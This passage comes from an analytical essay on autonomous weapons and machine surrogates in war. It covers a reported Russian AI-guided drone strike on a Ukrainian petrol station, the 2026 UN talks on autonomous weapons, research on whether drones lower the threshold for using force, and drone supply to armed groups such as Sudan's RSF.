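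Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes how Ukrainian investigators think the weapon worked. An operator programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and it could stay on course using stored images of the terrain. Near the station, it searched for objects it had been trained to recognise, probably propane tanks, and picked one to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the weapon failed to get round a building on the way.

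The investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering, but a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without choosing a target. The unencrypted code is better evidence, because Ukrainian experts say it showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. Their account comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that the *Times* reporters photographed came from two other drones. The account is still plausible, since Ukrainians had found similar wreckage before July and both armies are experimenting with such weapons.

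Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers earlier, near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. According to Meduza, the two armies have until now used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator has already chosen.

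Of the parties that might answer for the drone, Nvidia is the furthest removed from its use. It confirmed that the photographs showed its module, but said it doesn't sell the part in Russia and can't track what resellers do with it. The module is a civilian product for robots and cameras. Neither a staff protest like Google's nor a law on weapons engineers would have kept it out of the drone.

The Russian developers are much more directly connected to the deaths. They trained the software to attack a type of object, and a propane tank looks the same at a barracks as at a petrol station. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime, even though the three people who died weren't the target. If these developers built the system during the war, McFarland and McCormack's point about timing would not protect them.

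Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* quotes the commander of the city's air defences, Colonel Serhii Minaiev, as saying that machines are making the decision to attack. That is true of the last few seconds, but people had already made the decisions that matter most for blame. An operator had selected a petrol station in a city, and someone had let an experimental weapon fly there.

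The drone's mistake also matters less because, even if it had worked as intended, it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station while people nearby were running for shelter. Sparrow's gap would be wider if Russia had sent the drone to an army fuel depot and it had attacked a petrol station instead.

The obstacle in this case is enforcement, because Russia rejects the International Criminal Court's authority. Neither Meduza nor The Insider names a Russian developer, operator or commander, but prosecutors may not need to identify everyone involved. In 2024, the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures over strikes on Ukraine's power grid without naming the crew behind each missile.

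### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The chair of an expert group told a UN preparatory committee that the group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report. Reaching Critical Will noted that during the drafting, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that didn't allow meaningful human control.

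Support for binding rules was broad before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution in late October. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

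Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the draft text on AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the last night of talks. His publisher, Lex International, advocates such rules, so he is not neutral, but his account is detailed. At around two in the morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

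On 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin this year. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later, its president told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

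For now, autonomous weapons fall under the same laws of war as any other weapon, including the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions. Løvold concludes that states serious about stricter rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Opponents of landmines did this in the 1990s and secured a separate ban in 1997. Russia, the United States and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without them too.

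## Whether machine surrogates make force easier to use and weaken the state's monopoly on it

Rules on autonomous weapons mostly govern how armies fight once a war has started, but Krieg also worries that surrogates make wars easier to start. When a government fights without its own soldiers, fewer of them die, so newspapers and voters take less notice. Members of parliament then have less reason to question the operation or vote against it. A leader who expects little resistance may use force where sending troops would have been unthinkable, and may keep fighting for longer.

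The reasoning goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1795 that people who had to do the fighting and pay for it would be very cautious about starting a war.

### Cabinet warfare and last resort

Krieg thinks twentieth-century wars were naturally limited because they used public money and citizens' lives. He calls war without this check "cabinet warfare", and in Polytechnique Insights he compares modern leaders to eighteenth-century princes, who "fought wars as they individually saw fit". With surrogates, a government can stay indefinitely in a distant conflict that isn't vital to its interests, even if it could never have persuaded the public to support it.

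The comparison works well for oversight but less well for restraint. Princes had to pay for expensive professional armies, and many of their wars had limited aims. The governments that conscripted their citizens in the twentieth century were able to fight the two largest wars in history because whole societies took part.

Cabinet warfare also creates a problem for just war theory, which requires states to try peaceful means before they fight. Williams reports that Krieg and Rickli think states less exposed to the burdens of war are likely to use force before it is a last resort. They add that a state can hardly claim legitimate authority for violence it has subcontracted to avoid accountability. Williams finds these problems familiar and thinks the ethics chapter is probably the book's weakest.

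The rule of last resort permits war only when no peaceful options remain, so a war that is easy to wage doesn't automatically break it. But a government with a weapon that is easy to use may stop looking for those options. Such weapons could also make a justified war possible. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) mention Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu's suggestion that governments might use drones to stop atrocities when they would not risk soldiers to do so.

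### Public support for strikes

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether Americans support an attack more readily when it puts no soldiers at risk. They wrote a news story about a planned US attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Each reader saw a randomly chosen version in which the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. In a representative sample of 1,000 adults, the odds that a reader expressed the strongest support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones. The difference was slightly larger in a second sample of 1,202 people recruited online. Support was not clearly higher for drones than for crewed aircraft in either sample.

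The effect is modest. More people supported the attack than opposed it even when it involved paratroopers, so drones would matter most to a leader facing a closely divided public. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, a high risk of civilian deaths affected people's choices more than whether drones or ground troops were used. They also point out that over 70 percent of Americans favoured invading Iraq in 2003, although the plan clearly required a large army.

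Even the modest effect may be partly an artefact. People who read that an army will use drones may guess at the reason, such as that the area is especially dangerous for soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three experiments in which the weather determined the choice of weapon. Support for drones and for ground troops no longer differed.

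Walsh and Schulzke also looked for a "moral hazard", meaning that people take greater risks when others bear the consequences. They asked whether drones would make respondents favor risky operations even when a non-violent option was available. They found no such effect, and respondents consistently wanted to try the non-violent option first. This is reassuring about the public, but it offers little evidence of how a cabinet would act in secret. Walsh and Schulzke acknowledge that citizens rarely get the clear list of options that the respondents had.

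Cyber operations may be a better example of force that voters hardly resist. In an experiment described in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, people supported them more than any other kind of attack, probably because they thought them less destructive and less likely to escalate. Expected harm to civilians was the strongest reason for opposing a strike. A weapon that seems unlikely to harm civilians may therefore lower the threshold for using force more than one that only protects soldiers.

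There is less evidence on autonomous weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national study from 2026, reports that surveys often find public opposition to them, whereas American experiments suggest that support depends on the situation. Many of those experiments used terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval. Walsh and Schulzke's use of al-Qaeda bases as targets may have had the same effect. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) says it is still unclear how uncrewed weapons affect decision-makers' readiness to use lethal force.

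### Parliamentary oversight

Public opinion constrains a government less if the government can use force without asking parliament. E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox* recounts how President Obama avoided a vote in Congress over Libya in 2011. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must withdraw American forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. White House lawyers argued that bombing Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because there were no American ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. The low risk to soldiers thus became a legal reason for not holding a vote. In 2019, the Trump administration made a similar argument about refuelling Saudi-led coalition jets and sharing intelligence for the war in Yemen.

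This is the strongest evidence for Krieg's argument, but it isn't mainly about drones. Crewed aircraft did most of the bombing in Libya, at little risk to their pilots. Congress also had more power than it used. In June 2011, the House of Representatives refused to authorise the Libyan operation, then refused to cut off most of its funding on the same day. In 2019, both chambers voted to end American support for the war in Yemen, and Trump vetoed the resolution.

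Secrecy can weaken oversight even after a parliament has voted. In 2015, the Dutch parliament approved non-lethal aid for moderate Syrian militias, on condition that it received frequent updates. Three years later, the newspaper *Trouw* revealed that more than 22 groups had received pick-up trucks, laptops and uniforms worth €25 million. The foreign ministry knew that some of them had abused human rights, and Dutch prosecutors had labelled one a terrorist organisation. The ministry responded by classifying the programme.

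Public attention can also come too late to change how a battle is fought. After the four-month battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa in 2017, the American-led coalition acknowledged 23 civilian casualties. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars spent two years collecting evidence with help from more than 3,000 online volunteers, and built a database of over 1,600 reported civilian deaths. Most major news outlets then covered the findings.

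It is harder to show that machines cause more interventions, or longer ones. Obama came to office promising to bring troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan, but greatly expanded drone strikes. The American campaign in Pakistan ran from 2004 to 2018, with more than 400 strikes. Walsh and Schulzke note that Congress offered little criticism of the drone programme under either Bush or Obama. This looks very much like the open-ended engagement Krieg describes. But without drones, Washington might have left the militants alone, or it might have sent crewed aircraft or troops. Walsh and Schulzke think the effect on public opinion is probably too small to cause a major increase in the number of wars. The case that drones start wars is considerably weaker than the case that low-risk force escapes oversight.

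### Escalation after a machine is lost

A weapon that makes it easier to enter a conflict may still make the conflict less likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. In each game, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft, and the team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed plane and the four people on board.

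All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests and shows of force.

Seven games are too few to rule out chance, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They chose from five options, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when a drone was lost than when a crewed aircraft was lost, even if the pilot had survived.

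Some incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack, though Trump had approved airstrikes before calling them off at the last moment.

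Lin-Greenberg's findings are consistent with the claim that drones make force easier to use. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about his later book, he says states are more willing to send drones into disputes and less likely to retaliate when they lose them. Another of his wargames suggested leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. This could lead to more clashes, with each less likely to cause a war.

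However, the calming effect applies only to the side that loses a machine, not to people whose relatives a drone has killed. It also depends on humans having time to think. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect autonomous weapons to make crises less stable, as rival armies compete for speed and hand over more decisions to machines. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to decide against going to war over a Predator. If the drone's software had fired back at once, some of Katunia's soldiers might have died before the discussion began.

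### The state as a remote manager of violence

In a review of the book, Harry Wingo of the US National Defense University credits Krieg and Rickli with observing that the state becomes "simply a remote manager of violence". The state directs and supplies the fighting, but machines and other people carry it out. Rickli goes further in his GCSP essay, arguing that large-scale violence is no longer the prerogative of states. He expects new technology to spread to armed groups and even individuals, because developers can't take back code they have released.

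In the sociologist Max Weber's classic definition, a state claims the exclusive right to use force within its territory, or to permit others to use it. A government keeps that right when it manages violence from a distance, whether it sends a drone instead of a pilot or hires a contractor on terms it can still enforce. Groups that use force without the state's permission do threaten its monopoly, and they often have a foreign patron. A state that backs such groups abroad may therefore destroy another state's monopoly while keeping its own.

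### Drones in the hands of armed groups

Rickli's main example is Islamic State, which fitted explosives to off-the-shelf drones in 2016 and 2017. In October 2016, one of its booby-trapped drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. Rickli says the group challenged American tactical air superiority for a time, and calls this a wake-up call. But Islamic State had captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014 without an air force, and it lost the city in 2017 despite its drones. The drones made the group more dangerous, but the Iraqi state had lost its monopoly on violence in Mosul before the group had them.

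Since then, small drones have become much more common. The Egmont Institute's *No Monopoly Left* traces their spread to armed groups and to states that previously had none, with Burkina Faso among its examples. Arduino (2025) estimates in *Drones, disinformation and guns-for-hire are reshaping conflict in Africa* that an explosive drone typically costs a few thousand dollars. Three of them and a skilled pilot can destroy a tank worth $3 million to $4 million. A militia without a wealthy patron can therefore threaten an army's expensive equipment.

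Long-range drones are harder to get, and an armed group usually needs a state to supply them. They can give the group some of the reach of a state. In 2025, drones bombed Port Sudan, a vital entry point for humanitarian aid. The Sudanese army blamed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group with no formal air force. According to *The Destabilising Role of the United Arab Emirates in African Conflicts* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP, numerous reports name the Emirates as a source of advanced long-range drones for armed groups, including the RSF.

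Drones can also help a government keep its monopoly on force. In autumn 2021, Ethiopia's government used drones from the Emirates to repel an offensive by rebels from the northern region of Tigray. In another country, the Emirates have strengthened the armed opponents of a recognised government.

### The Emirates and Sudan

The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, has been at war with the Sudanese army since April 2023. SWP regards the Emirates as his most important military, logistical and financial backer. The Emirates deny supporting him militarily.

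Soon after Sudan's war began, Krieg described the network behind Hemedti in Middle East Eye's *Gold, arms and mercenaries*. Hemedti had earlier provided thousands of fighters for the Saudi- and Emirati-led war in Yemen. Banks and front companies based in the Emirates supported the RSF's finances, and Dubai's gold market turned Sudanese gold into cash. Krieg thought that Abu Dhabi could no longer control this network, although it could still turn parts of it on and off.

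The comparison with eighteenth-century princes applies almost literally to the United Arab Emirates. SWP reports that a small circle around President Mohammed bin Zayed makes the decisions, and that the threshold for intervention is low because, until recently, interventions had hardly any political consequences at home. The leadership had no powerful parliament to avoid, but it still had reason to fear casualties. In September 2015, a single Houthi missile killed 45 Emirati soldiers in Yemen, a heavy loss for a country with only about a million citizens.

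In October 2025, the RSF captured el-Fasher, the last provincial capital in Darfur outside its control. It then massacred an estimated tens of thousands of civilians. A UN fact-finding mission said the attack had the hallmarks of genocide. Krieg's later Middle East Eye article, *The UAE has taken Sudan to the brink*, called the RSF Abu Dhabi's "primary surrogate" and argued that the UAE could help force a truce by stopping the flights and trucks and restricting the trade in Darfur's gold.

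This view is more confident than his earlier one, but the two are compatible, because a patron may be unable to control what fighters do in a captured city and still be able to cut off their ammunition. SWP cites a UN panel's count of 458 heavy transport flights to eastern Libya between October 2024 and the end of 2025, from Emirati military airports or a transit hub in Somalia. More than half went to Kufra, from which supplies reach the RSF. Supply on that scale gives the supplier a great deal of leverage.

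Outsiders have less influence over the war. When Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Somalia temporarily closed their airspace to these supply flights, Ethiopia became a more important route. The RSF also earns money from gold, so it might go on fighting for a while without Emirati help. The Sudanese army has its own foreign backers, over whom Abu Dhabi has much less influence.

This network still relies on people as well as machines. An Emirati security firm organised the recruitment of several hundred Colombian mercenaries for the RSF, and the US government says some served as drone pilots. The machines also make the patron's role harder to hide. Krieg notes that Abu Dhabi's involvement becomes harder to deny with each drone video, cargo manifest and satellite image.

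### Who controls the supply

States can sometimes take back the power they have delegated. Russia's Wagner Group fought in several African countries and became powerful in its own right. After its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a mutiny and died in 2023, Moscow dismantled the group and replaced it in Africa with a force called Africa Corps. Arduino concludes that the "puppeteer remains firmly in control".

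Autonomous weapons could spread more easily than earlier military technology. Altmann and Sauer point out that building them takes no rare ores or centrifuges, and that many of the parts come from civilian industry. They think minor powers, and perhaps armed groups, could build crude versions. But weapons that can defeat a modern army must meet much higher standards, so the countries and companies with the best chips, satellites, data and engineers may gain power even as simple drones spread.

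The companies are a problem for the state's monopoly too. In 2022, Elon Musk effectively vetoed a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships by refusing a request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea. Krieg and Rickli recognise part of this problem. In Williams's summary, they warn that arms control and research budgets are less effective tools when so much innovation happens outside government.

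Rickli still expects traditional war between states to persist. A war between the United States and China would require fleets, missile stocks and industries far beyond any militia's means.
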